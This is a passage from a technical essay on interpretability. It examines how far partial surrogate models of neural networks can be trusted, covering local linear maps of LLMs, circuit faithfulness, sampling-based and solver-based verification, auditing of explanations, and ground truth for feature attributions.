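Even a large language model has an exact linear surrogate if the domain is a single prompt. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) computes such surrogates for models from several families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. The method works because each nonlinear step in these models multiplies or divides one quantity by another. For example, the activation function Swish is x times sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1.

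Golden runs the model on a prompt, records the value of sigmoid(x) and holds it fixed, so that x is only multiplied by a constant. He does the same with the divisor in each normalisation step and with the attention shares. The remaining computation is linear, so the final hidden state equals a sum with one term per token, each a matrix times that token's embedding. In 32-bit arithmetic, this sum reproduced the model's result with a relative error of about one in a million.

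Applying the same procedure to a ReLU network gives the effective matrix, which is exact throughout a linear region. But the sigmoid's value changes whenever x does, so Golden must compute new matrices for every prompt.

For a single Swish neuron at x = 1, the sigmoid is 0.73, so the fixed version is 0.73x. This is exact at x = 1, but at x = 2 it gives 1.46 where Swish gives 1.76. It also gets the effect of small changes around x = 1 wrong, because its slope is 0.73 and the slope of Swish there is 0.93. Golden accepts that the matrices fail a short distance from the input, but points out that text consists of separate tokens, so few people need a map that holds between them. That is a fair defence of the method as a description of one prediction, but it does not help a reader who wants to know what would happen if one word were different.

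More than one linear map can also be exact at the same input. The MLP layers in Llama 3 multiply Swish(a), which is a times the sigmoid of a, by another number, b, and compute both from the layer's input. Golden fixes Swish(a), which makes the product linear in b. Fixing b and the sigmoid instead would make it linear in a. If a = 1 and b = 2, the product is 1.46, which equals 0.73b under the first choice and 1.46a under the second. Both are exact, but the first attributes the whole product to b and the second attributes it to a.

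For any function and any single nonzero input, some linear map matches the function's output exactly. For a function of one number, the map's slope is the output divided by the input. The fact that such a map exists for every prompt is therefore not evidence that language models are close to linear.

Golden's findings about the matrices themselves are more informative. Each matrix has millions of entries (about 9.4 million per token in Llama 3.2 3B), but a few directions account for most of its effect. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.1 8B continues with "Golden", the leading directions in later layers correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "Oakland". Fixing different factors might give different directions.

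The local replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues build for each prompt is exact for a similar reason. It takes its attention patterns, and the corrections for the transcoder's errors, from the original model's run on that prompt. If an MLP layer contributes 10 to some quantity and the transcoder contributes 9, the correction is a constant 1. The constant has no inputs, so the replacement model includes the missing amount but doesn't show what produced it.

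These errors are substantial. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, and the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had an error of 21.7 per cent. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues for the 10-million-part transcoder, paths made only of readable parts carried about 61 per cent of the influence on the prediction.

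Because its attention patterns are fixed, the local model also cannot explain why information moves between tokens, though it can trace which information moves. In one example, the network completes the acronym in the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the local model. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly through its effect on the attention patterns, so a surrogate with an exact output may miss a word's main effect.

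Having a separate exact model for each prompt is much weaker than having a single model that is exact on all prompts. Building a local replacement model or a set of Golden's matrices for a prompt requires first running the original network on that prompt, so neither can predict the network's output on a new prompt.

### A box around the input

A surrogate that covers a region around an input can make such predictions. Anchors (Ribeiro et al., 2018) searches for a region in which the classifier's output hardly ever changes. For continuous data, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe the region as a box with a lower and an upper limit on each feature, inside which the surrogate's output is constant. An explanation of a loan decision might be that the network approves nearly everyone with an income above 50,000 and debts below 10,000.

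The method has to trade coverage against local loss. In the yes-or-no version of the four-region network, the answer is "yes" for 37.5 per cent of inputs. These inputs form a sector with one diagonal edge, which a box cannot follow. For the constant answer "yes", three possible boxes give:

| Box | Local mass | Local loss |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ above 0, x₂ above 0 | 25% | 0 |
| x₁ above −0.5, x₂ above 0 | 35% | 5% |
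| Any x₁, x₂ above 0 | 50% | 25% |

A box on which "yes" is always right can cover at most a quarter of the inputs, so even the largest one leaves out a third of the cases in which the network answers "yes". A constant answer also doesn't show which inputs matter inside the box or what happens just outside it. For example, the loan rule doesn't settle whether the network would approve an applicant with an income of 49,000.

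Boxes become very small when there are many inputs. With 20 independent inputs, a box that spans the middle half of each covers about one case in a million. Leaving some inputs unrestricted makes the box larger, but this works only if the network's answer does not depend much on them. Small boxes also make an explanation harder for outsiders to check.

LIME and gradient-based methods fit a linear model near an input, but they don't specify the region where it applies, as a box does. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg interpret gradient methods as explanations on a ball of small radius, but the radius varies between methods and users rarely see it. They could not fit SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the input features, into their definition because it is unclear what region or local classifier it implies.

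### A task or a data distribution

Researchers who study language models usually choose a task, such as adding two numbers, as the domain and represent it with a dataset. The surrogate might be a circuit or a simplified version of the whole model.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models still match the originals outside the data used to build them, starting with small transformers trained to close brackets. They trained the transformers on 200,000 sequences such as ([]){}, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The transformers were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and right about 75 per cent of the time on sequences with deeper nesting.

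The researchers then simplified the second of the two attention layers. An attention head compares lists of numbers, called keys and queries, to select which tokens to attend to. The simplified head kept only the directions in which these lists varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, where the original was still almost perfect, the two models often disagreed.

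Friedman and colleagues found that the strongest directions encoded coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even. This was enough for familiar sequences. The simplification removed the finer distinctions that the model needed for unfamiliar sequences, because they accounted for little of the variation in the training data.

They also tried a simplification that did not depend on data, in which each token gives all its attention to the highest-scoring earlier token. It matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. A surrogate can therefore make a network look more reliable on new inputs than it is, not only less reliable.

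The results were more mixed for models trained to complete Java code. The simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but agreement did not clearly drop for Java functions with deeper nesting. When the researchers simplified an attention head that copied names from earlier in a function, agreement on repeated names was 75 per cent for Java and as low as 61 per cent for the other languages. All the models were small, and the researchers simplified one layer or head at a time, so the study does not show how large the gap would be for a full circuit in a large model.

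More recent work has found similar failures in larger models, even when the task stays the same. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made 32 variants of four tasks by changing features such as the wording or the number of people mentioned. For each variant, they found a circuit made up of the top 5 per cent of a model's connections. They scored circuits as follows:

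faithfulness = (circuit's score − baseline) / (full model's score − baseline)

The score is how much more weight the model gives the right answer than a particular wrong one, and the baseline is the score with every component disabled. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit has the same score as the full model.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. In 43 pairs, the circuit found on each variant also worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the prompt listed objects and their boxes, and the model had to name what a certain box contained. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But for repeated sequences, the circuits transferred in both directions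 in all nine pairs, so a change in surface form does not always matter.

A high faithfulness score does not show that a circuit describes a single mechanism either. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the circuit for the box task had 0.12 on addition. Rai and colleagues then searched for one circuit using an equal mixture of both tasks. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as high as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Only 28 per cent of its connections appeared in both separate circuits, while 70 per cent appeared in just one, so the search had in effect combined two circuits.

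Faithfulness over a dataset also depends on how researchers average it, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) discusses. Suppose that, on two prompts, the full model scores 10 and 0.1, while the circuit scores 9 and −0.4. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's total gives 0.85. Averaging the two ratios, 0.9 and −4, gives −1.55. The paper favours dividing the totals, because a prompt on which the full model scores near zero can otherwise dominate the average. The disadvantage is that the result then barely reflects how well the circuit matches the model on such prompts.

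Choosing between circuits by their faithfulness scores can also go wrong. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits that automated methods had produced for the same task. Depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on held-out test data in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. These comparisons filled in the parts of the model outside each circuit with values from other inputs. When the researchers used average values instead, the highest rate rose from 24.4 to 46.2 per cent, which is not much better than choosing at random.

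Some of these failures may come from the network instead of the surrogate, because a network can use different components on different data. For classifiers, *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) distinguishes circuit drift, where the circuit for a class changes when the data change, from circuit entanglement, where the circuits for different classes become too similar. After either change, an accurate account of the old circuit would not describe the new one.

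One response is to leave out components that are sensitive to changes in the data, as *Certified Circuits* (2026) does for image classifiers. When the researchers repeated the search on altered sets of images, the new circuits generally overlapped more with the original ones than they did under standard methods. On ImageNet-O, a collection of anomalous images, however, the overlap varied widely for both approaches. A circuit that is stable in this way is more likely to apply to new data, but only if that data differs from the original in ways similar to those tested.

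### Describing where a surrogate applies

A partial surrogate needs a rule for which inputs it covers, and that rule is part of the explanation. Without any limit on the rule, one could make any formula g exact by defining its domain R as the set of inputs on which g agrees with the network. The surrogate would then have zero local loss, and possibly high coverage, but nobody could tell whether it applied to a new input without running the network.

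Each linear region of a ReLU network has a proper rule for where its formula applies, but the rule can be far longer than the formula. The network that predicted forest types has 54 inputs and 96 hidden neurons. Within a region, the formula for each output has 54 coefficients and a constant. Up to 96 inequalities define the region, each with the same number of terms, so the rule can contain 5,280 numbers before redundant inequalities are removed. That is almost as many as the roughly 5,600 weights and biases in the hidden layers, which make up most of the network.

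In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) write a model that adapts to its context as f(x; θ(c)), where θ(c) gives the parameters for context c. For a ReLU network, c could be the activation pattern and θ(c) the matching linear formula. For Golden's method, c is the whole prompt. The formula is simple once θ(c) is known, but all the complexity may have moved into θ. Yao, Jia and colleagues also note that a separate set of parameters for every observation cannot be determined from the data without further assumptions, such as that similar contexts have similar parameters. Golden's choice of which factors to fix is an assumption of this kind.

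A task description avoids the length problem but is less precise. Rai and colleagues' results show that the rule "questions about which object is in which box" can cover inputs on which the circuit fails. The narrower rule "questions about the first of eight objects" may still be too broad. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, lists the fidelity of such stand-in models as an open problem.

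### Hybrid and combined models

One way around the problem is to make the decisions with a hybrid model, which uses a simple rule to send some inputs to a readable model and the rest to a network. The four-region network can be turned into a hybrid that returns 2x₂ when x₁ is greater than |x₂| and runs the original network otherwise, without changing any outputs. A quarter of Gaussian inputs then get a fully readable answer, and anyone can tell which ones by checking the rule.

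On the inputs it handles, the readable model produces the system's answer, so it cannot misrepresent how the system reaches that answer, even if it differs from the network it replaces. The differences may lower the system's accuracy, but not necessarily by much, since Vidal and Ferry point out that many models often reach nearly the same accuracy while relying on different features. A hybrid leaves the remaining inputs unexplained, and it does not explain the original network.

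Combined causal models keep the original network and use different explanations for different inputs. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 Small to add three whole numbers from 1 to 10, then looked for the order in which it added them. One hypothesis was that at a certain layer the network had added the first two numbers but not yet the third.

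To test this hypothesis, they ran the network on two sums, such as 1 + 2 + 3 and 4 + 5 + 6. Part of the layer was supposed to hold the total of the first two numbers, which is 9 for the second sum. They copied that part's values from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the network should then answer 9 + 3 = 12. They measured mechanistic faithfulness as the share of such swaps that gave the predicted result.

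The network kept the three numbers separate up to the fourth layer and had added all of them by the end. In between, every informative hypothesis was right for only some of the swaps. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a hypothesis with a 70 per cent success rate in such a case is mostly right or completely misleading. They assign each input to the hypothesis that fits it, and inputs that fit none to a trivial model. This model claims only that the network somehow computes the total, so it is always right but explains nothing.

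They call the share of inputs assigned to an informative hypothesis the strength of the combined model, which is a form of coverage for claims about internal steps. To assign inputs, they set a required level of faithfulness and repeatedly pick the hypothesis that can cover the most remaining inputs at that level. In a second experiment, GPT-2 Small evaluated logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. At 100 per cent faithfulness, single hypotheses covered at most half of the inputs, while two combinations covered 75 and 88 per cent. At 80 per cent, single hypotheses could cover every input, so combining them made no difference.

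The higher coverage comes partly from choosing the groups after seeing the results. Pîslar and colleagues tested every possible input and used the results to assign inputs to groups, so they had no inputs left to check the grouping. They illustrate the idea with a network that adds in a different order depending on whether the first number is at most 3, from 4 to 6, or larger. That rule would be readable, but the search itself produces lists of inputs, and someone would still have to find out what the inputs on each list have in common.

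Rai and colleagues face a similar difficulty, because they have to run the full model to tell which of their circuits applies to a new prompt. They measure how much each connection in the model matters for each prompt, group prompts with similar patterns, and find a separate circuit for each group. Assigning a new prompt to a group requires the same measurements. Researchers do not need to know in advance which variants of a task exist, and the resulting circuits behave differently enough to suggest real differences in mechanism, though Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses.

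## Checking a model that holds on only some inputs

Anyone who can run the network can test whether a partial surrogate holds in its domain by checking a sample of inputs. Access to the weights sometimes makes a proof possible. Some methods instead search for a region or circuit that passes such a test.

| Check | What it requires | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Random inputs from the domain and the network's output on each | A limit on how often the two models disagree, for one distribution and at a stated level of confidence |
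| Proof | The network's weights | A limit on how far apart the two models can be on any input in the domain |
| Search for a region or circuit | Repeated samples or repeated proofs | A region where a given surrogate holds, or a circuit that holds in a given region, with the same certainty as the underlying test |

### Random draws

Suppose a network and its surrogate disagree on 0.1 per cent of the inputs in the domain. The chance of finding no disagreement in 3,000 independent random inputs is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5 per cent, and it would be lower if disagreement were more common. A tester who finds none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the disagreement rate is below 0.1 per cent. In general, n random inputs without a disagreement give an upper limit of about 3/n, so a limit of 0.01 per cent requires about 30,000 inputs. One disagreement in 3,000 inputs would raise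 the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

These numbers are the same for a network with two inputs and for one with two million, so sampling remains practical for models that are too large for a proof. But the tester has to choose the surrogate before drawing the sample. If someone tries 100 surrogates on the same 3,000 sampled inputs, and each disagrees with the network 0.1 per cent of the time, about five will appear perfect by luck.

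The limit also applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. In the yes-or-no version of the four-region network, the rule "yes if x₂ is positive" is wrong only in the left wedge. If x₁ averages 2 with the usual spread, few inputs fall in that wedge, so the rule is wrong about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the average later drops to −2, it is wrong about 42 per cent of the time.

Small domains are hard to sample. About a quarter of standard Gaussian inputs land in the right wedge, so collecting 3,000 of them there takes about 12,000 draws. The box with 20 inputs from the previous section covers about one case in a million, so the same test would take about three billion draws. The tester could instead generate points evenly inside the box, but many of them might be combinations that never occur in practice, in which case the error rate would not describe real cases.

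### Auditing explanations from outside

Explanations are harder to check for outsiders who cannot run the network. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg imagine a company that screens job applications and gives each applicant a decision with a local explanation. An auditor, or a group of applicants who pool their information, sees n randomly chosen applicants with their decisions and explanations, but cannot submit invented applications. The auditor must use this sample to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss exceeds a tolerance γ.

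The auditor can check an explanation only against other applicants who fall inside its region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg define the locality λ of a set of explanations as the smallest local mass among them. A region of mass λ contains about nλ of the n applicants. If λ is one in a million and the auditor has 100,000 applicants, most regions of that mass will contain only the person whose decision is being explained.

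Their first theorem states that the number of applicants an auditor needs can grow roughly as 1/λ. For every auditing method, and almost any distribution of applicants, some classifier and some set of explanations with locality λ will defeat it. The estimate will be wrong by more than the permitted error at least a third of the time unless n is greater than

c / (ε · λ^(1 − c′ε))

Here ε is the permitted error, and c and c′ are constants. The theorem holds even if every region is a box with a constant answer, as in the Anchors method. An auditor cannot always succeed by combining weak evidence from many regions, because the proof constructs classifiers for which a handful of applicants per region carry no information about the quality of the explanations. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular company's explanations may be easier to audit.

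A second theorem shows that auditing is possible when the regions are large enough. The auditor splits the applicants into two groups and uses the second group to test the explanations given to the first. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of applicants that suffices is

1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

The permitted error now has two parts, the relative error ε₁ in the tolerance γ and the error ε₂ in the estimated share. If γ and ε₁ are both 0.1 and λ is 1 per cent, the second term is one million. With the same γ and ε₁, it is ten billion if λ is one in a million.

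Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show how small the regions may have to be, using data that lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with a third of the data on each. The middle sphere has radius 1, the inner one is very slightly smaller, and the outer one is very slightly larger. The classifier gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the inner and outer ones. An explanation consists of a ball and a linear classifier, so its decision boundary is flat.

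A flat boundary can pass between two nearly touching spheres only over a tiny patch, because the spheres curve away from it. Beyond that patch, the linear classifier must misclassify many points on one sphere or the other. The theorem states that, for any point on the outer sphere, the explanation has either a local loss of at least 1/6 or a local mass of at most 3^(1−d). In 20 dimensions, that mass is less than one in a billion. The exact figure is less certain than the geometry, because one step of the 2024 proof appears to use an inequality in the wrong direction. That step assumes that a cap extending 60 degrees from its centre covers at most 3^(1−d) of a sphere, but in three dimensions such a cap covers a quarter of the sphere, which is more than the assumed limit of a ninth.

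Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect real explanations of images to have equally small regions, though they did not measure any. Researchers usually judge such explanations by eye, and a linear formula tailored to one photograph is unlikely to work on another. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think Anchors can give explanations that outsiders can audit for tabular data with few features.

They conclude that people without access to the model, such as a group of users, can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy. In their view, the only solution is an independent auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data. They leave open what access would be enough. Even permission to run the model on inputs of the auditor's choice would help, because the auditor could then test 3,000 points in one region, however small. The auditor would still need to generate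 realistic points.

An explanation can pass the audit and still mislead, because it might predict the decisions well by using a feature that the network ignores, as in Rudin's objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore treat low local loss as necessary but not sufficient for trust.

### Searching for a region by sampling

Many methods produce an explanation without stating the region where it applies. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents Ecertify, which tries to find that region afterwards using only queries to the model. It looks for the largest box, centred on the explained input and equally wide in every direction, in which the explanation has at least a given fidelity at every point. Fidelity at a point is 1 minus the difference between the model's output and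 the explanation's. The main experiments require a fidelity of at least 0.75, so the explanation's output may differ from the model's by up to 0.25.

Ecertify queries up to a fixed number of points in a candidate box. If they all have the required fidelity, it tries a larger box, usually one twice as wide. If any point fails, it tries a width halfway between the failed box and the last one that passed. In the experiments, it tried ten boxes and reported the largest that passed. The simplest version spreads its queries evenly. An adaptive version first queries clusters of points around random centres, then concentrates on the clusters with the lowest fidelity.

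For evenly spread queries, the probability that the search comes within a chosen margin of the true worst fidelity is at least

1 − exp(−QF)

Q is the number of queries, and F is the share of the searched region where the fidelity is within that margin of the worst. With Q = 3,000 and F = 0.1 per cent, the probability is at least 95 per cent, by the same calculation as for random draws. If F is one in a million, the guarantee falls to 0.3 per cent. Nobody knows F in advance, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the fidelities at the queried inputs. If every query missed a small region of low-fidelity inputs, the real guarantee would be weaker, but the estimate would not change.

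Ecertify was first tested on artificial functions with known correct answers. With d inputs, the correct box extends 1/d from the centre in each direction. For ten inputs and 10,000 queries, the three versions reported average distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.117. The 0.117 average means that some of the third version's boxes contained points where the explanation fails. For 1,000 inputs, the averages were 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0009, against a correct value of 0.001.

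The researchers also applied the method to two image classifiers, one of them a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and to tree-based models for credit and heart data. The correct widths for these models are unknown, so the main evidence for the reported widths is that different search strategies usually found similar ones. Regions for LIME explanations were typically much wider than those for SHAP, but LIME was often less accurate at the explained input, where SHAP typically matches the model exactly. LIME's fidelity at the centre of the box was 0.87 for one credit applicant and below 0.75 for another, so LIME had no region for the second applicant. Dhurandhar and colleagues warn that the reported widths can be wrong and can vary between runs.

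Knowing how fast the model's output can change makes part of the search unnecessary. Suppose a linear explanation is exact at the centre, the model's output changes by at most l per unit of distance, and the explanation's output changes by at most a. The gap between them then grows by at most l + a per unit, which proves, without any queries, that it stays within a tolerance τ up to a distance of τ/(l + a).

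However, the guaranteed distance can be much shorter than the true one. For the four-region network and the formula 2x₂, both l and a are 2. A tolerance of 0.5 therefore gives a guaranteed distance of 0.125 around the point (1.5, 0), but the formula is exact up to a distance of about 1.06. The guaranteed distance is shorter because it is calculated for the case where the outputs of the network and the formula change in opposite directions, which never happens near this point.

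### Proving agreement on a box

The weights make a much better proof possible. The four-region network is f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Take the box where x₁ is between 1 and 2 and x₂ is between −0.5 and 0.5. The smallest and largest values of each sum follow from the ends of these intervals:

- x₁ + x₂ is between 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.
- x₁ − x₂ is between 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 2 + 0.5 = 2.5.

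Both sums are positive everywhere in the box, so both neurons are on. The network therefore computes (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, and the surrogate is exact at every point in the box.

Now widen the box so that x₂ can be as large as 1.5. The first sum is still always positive, but x₁ − x₂ is now between −0.5 and 2.5, so the second neuron can be on or off. There are two cases:

- If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, the network still computes 2x₂.
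- If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second neuron is off and the network computes x₁ + x₂. This differs from 2x₂ by x₁ − x₂, which is no lower than −0.5.

The largest gap is at (1, 1.5), where the network outputs 2.5 and the formula gives 3. The surrogate is no longer exact, but the calculation proves it is within 0.5 of the network throughout the wider box.

A proof can also find errors that sampling is likely to miss. If x₂ can reach 1.02, the formula is wrong in a small triangle that makes up about 0.013 per cent of the box. There is about a two-thirds chance that 3,000 uniformly random points would all miss it. A tester who then reported an error rate below 0.1 per cent would be right, but the formula would still not be exact. The interval calculation reveals the problem because it gives −0.02 as the smallest value of x₁ − x₂.

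The check must apply intervals to the difference between the two models, not to each model separately. In the original box, subtracting the intervals for the two neurons puts the network's output between −2 and 2, while 2x₂ is between −1 and 1. From these ranges alone, the two outputs could be as much as 3 apart, although they are equal everywhere in the box. The separate ranges don't capture that both outputs depend on the same x₁ and x₂.

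### Solvers for larger networks

Automatic solvers for ReLU networks extend this calculation to many neurons. They look for an input in the region where the network and the surrogate differ by more than the tolerance. The usual procedure has these steps:

1. Calculate the interval of possible sums for each neuron, layer by layer. A neuron whose interval is entirely positive or entirely negative is linear throughout the region.
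2. Enclose the graph of every other ReLU between straight lines, and use these lines to bound the difference between the two models.
3. Stop if the bound is within the tolerance, because this proves that the surrogate holds.
4. Otherwise, choose an undecided neuron, treat its on and off states as separate cases, and repeat the procedure for each. Some solvers divide the input region instead.
5. Stop if any case produces an actual input where the gap is too large.

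In the wider box of the previous example, let t = x₁ − x₂. The network minus the formula is then t − ReLU(t). For t from −0.5 to 2.5, the graph of ReLU lies on or above the line t and on or below the line (5/6)(t + 0.5), which joins the graph's endpoints. Together, these lines put the difference between −0.5 and 0, so step 2 finds the right answer without splitting any cases. In deeper networks, the lines also allow combinations of values that no real input produces, so the bounds become looser from layer to layer and the solver has to split cases.

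Each split can double the number of cases, so 30 undecided neurons can lead to about a billion. Probably no method can avoid this kind of growth for every network. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two ReLU networks ever differ by at least a given amount within a region is NP-complete. Checking whether the networks differ that much on a proposed input is easy, since it only requires running each network once. But as with every NP-complete problem, no known algorithm finds a solution efficiently in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

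The proof shows that a fast test for equivalence could also decide whether any input makes a single network behave in a specified way, a problem already known to be hard. It adds a few ReLU neurons to the network so that an input on which the two models disagree is also a solution to the older problem. The check is still hard when the surrogate is linear, because it then amounts to checking a ReLU network against a linear condition on its output, which is NP-hard in general. But this is a worst-case result, and many regions leave only a few neurons undecided.

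If the two networks have a similar structure, a solver can track the difference between each pair of matching neurons. *ReluDiff* (2020) does this with intervals and splits the input region when the bounds are too loose. For example, rounding a weight of 1.9 to 2 changes a neuron's output from ReLU(1.9x) to ReLU(2x). For x between 0 and 10, bounding the two outputs separately gives intervals of 0 to 19 and 0 to 20, which allow a gap of up to 20. Bounding the difference directly gives at most 1, because the difference is 0.1x. *NeuroDiff* (2020) refines this method with finer approximations. The method suits a compressed copy of a network better than a decision tree, which has no neurons to match with the network's.

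### Circuits with guarantees over a region

A circuit's parts do match those of the network, because they come from it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a solver to find circuits whose outputs stay within a set tolerance of the full network's throughout a region of inputs. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use the solver to bound the difference between the two outputs. Starting with every component, they try removing one at a time, and leave it out only if the solver proves that the circuit remains within the tolerance.

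They tested this on four small image networks. The largest had 72 convolutional filters, each of which applies one set of weights across an image. Each circuit had to work for three test images and for every image close to one of them. For handwritten digits, "close" meant no pixel differed by more than 0.01. For comparison, they also built circuits by checking the output on only the three images. The table gives average circuit sizes.

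| Network | Components | Size when checked on three images | Share of those circuits that held nearby | Size when proved | Time for proof method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | About 30 neurons | 12.6 | 19% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 47% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 28% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 10% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

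The proved circuits were only slightly larger, and all of them held throughout their regions. Hadad and colleagues call the comparison method sampling-based, but it tested only the three original images. Testing thousands of random points nearby would probably have caught some of the failures, but the experiment does not show how many.

The guarantees are also fairly loose. The circuit's score for the correct class could differ from the network's by up to 2 for digits and everyday objects, and by up to 5 for traffic signs, so the circuit and the network could still choose different classes. When the researchers instead required the correct class to keep the highest score in the digit network, 73 per cent of the circuits checked on three images also met this requirement on nearby inputs. Those circuits had about 5 neurons on average, compared with about 12 for the proved circuits.

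The networks could be simplified less over larger regions. When each pixel of a digit could vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average proved circuit grew from 15.8 to 28.8 neurons, which was most of the network. For aircraft taxiing, when the permitted variation doubled from 0.005 to 0.01, the circuit kept an average of 7.9 of the 8 filters. Even the larger regions contain only images that look almost identical to one of the three originals, so they cover very little of the data.

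A circuit's output also depends on what replaces the components outside it, often zeros or averages. Hadad and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the outside components could take any values they would have for some input in a region. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits built with zeros or averages passed, depending on the network and the choice of values. The solver could again produce circuits that always passed, but for everyday objects these kept about 66 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes to find on average.

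Proving that a circuit works does not prove that it is as small as possible. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a circuit with three components that compute x₂, x₁ and x₁, where each input is 0 or 1. The circuit combines them with XOR, under which two equal values cancel out, so the output is x₂. Removing any one component makes the circuit wrong for some inputs, so a search that removes one at a time would keep all three. But removing both copies of x₁ leaves only x₂, which gives the same output. The researchers prove that their search avoids this problem if the circuit must pass both of their tests at once, the second region includes the first, and the outside components can take their possible values in any combination.

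The solver had 45 seconds for each search through on and off cases. In the main comparison for nearby images, it gave no result for 1 to 5 per cent of the circuits built without proofs, and the published percentages exclude these circuits. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current solvers cannot handle state-of-the-art models, and the digit network in their experiments has only about 10,500 weights and biases.

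## What could serve as the true explanation

Researchers can check a surrogate by comparing its outputs with the network's, but many explanations do not predict outputs. A feature attribution, for example, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output, and running the network does not produce the correct numbers for comparison. To judge whether an attribution is right, researchers need a reference answer, or ground truth. They have taken it from human judgement, the rule that generated the data, a mechanism deliberately built into the network, and an exact rewriting of the network.

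### Human judgement

Rumbelow argues against the easiest test of an explanation, which is whether it looks sensible. Her example is a network that detects hate speech in tweets. A new method highlights the words that the network supposedly relies on, and because these are the hateful ones, the inventors conclude that their method works. As with her cat classifier, this assumes that the network relies on the same things as a person would.

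Her second example is images generated to activate a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. The first results look like noise, so researchers adjust the procedure until something recognisable appears, such as fur. They therefore select the image partly because they like it.

When an explanation looks wrong, the method may have failed, or it may have correctly shown that the network relies on the wrong thing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that visual inspection cannot distinguish the two cases. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this uncertainty the blame problem and finds it in most ways of testing explanations.

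An experiment with chest X-rays shows how large the effect can be. In *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise lung conditions and explained its predictions with Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap of the image regions that most influence a prediction. Radiologists had outlined the affected areas. The researchers made two more versions of the network, one trained to move its heatmaps inside the outlines and the other to move them outside.

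In the table, AUC measures how well the network separates patients with the condition from those without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The hit rate is the share of images in which the heatmap's highest point falls inside the outline.

| Network | Atelectasis: AUC | Atelectasis: hit rate | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: AUC | Enlarged cardiomediastinum: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
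| Trained to point inside | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained to point outside | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Grad-CAM looks poor or excellent depending on the network, although the three networks are about equally accurate. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such comparisons mainly evaluate the network. But the extra training rewarded the heatmaps directly, so it may have changed which areas they highlight without much changing what the network relies on. Comparing the heatmaps with the radiologists' outlines is not enough to tell whether the network now relies on different areas or mainly the heatmaps changed.

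Another approach is to ask people to predict the network's answer from the explanation, then check their predictions against its actual output. Akhavan Rahnama objects that participants may succeed because they already know the subject, or fail because they misunderstand the task. Human judgement is still the right standard for whether a reader understands an explanation, or whether a network uses the evidence a doctor would want it to use. But judging which evidence the network uses requires an explanation already known to be accurate.

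### The rule that generated the data

Researchers who generate their own data know the correct rule. Amiri, Weber and colleagues, in *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, created 54 imaginary loan applications, with whole-number codes for job history (x₁), credit score (x₂) and debt (x₃). Applicants with a job are accepted if

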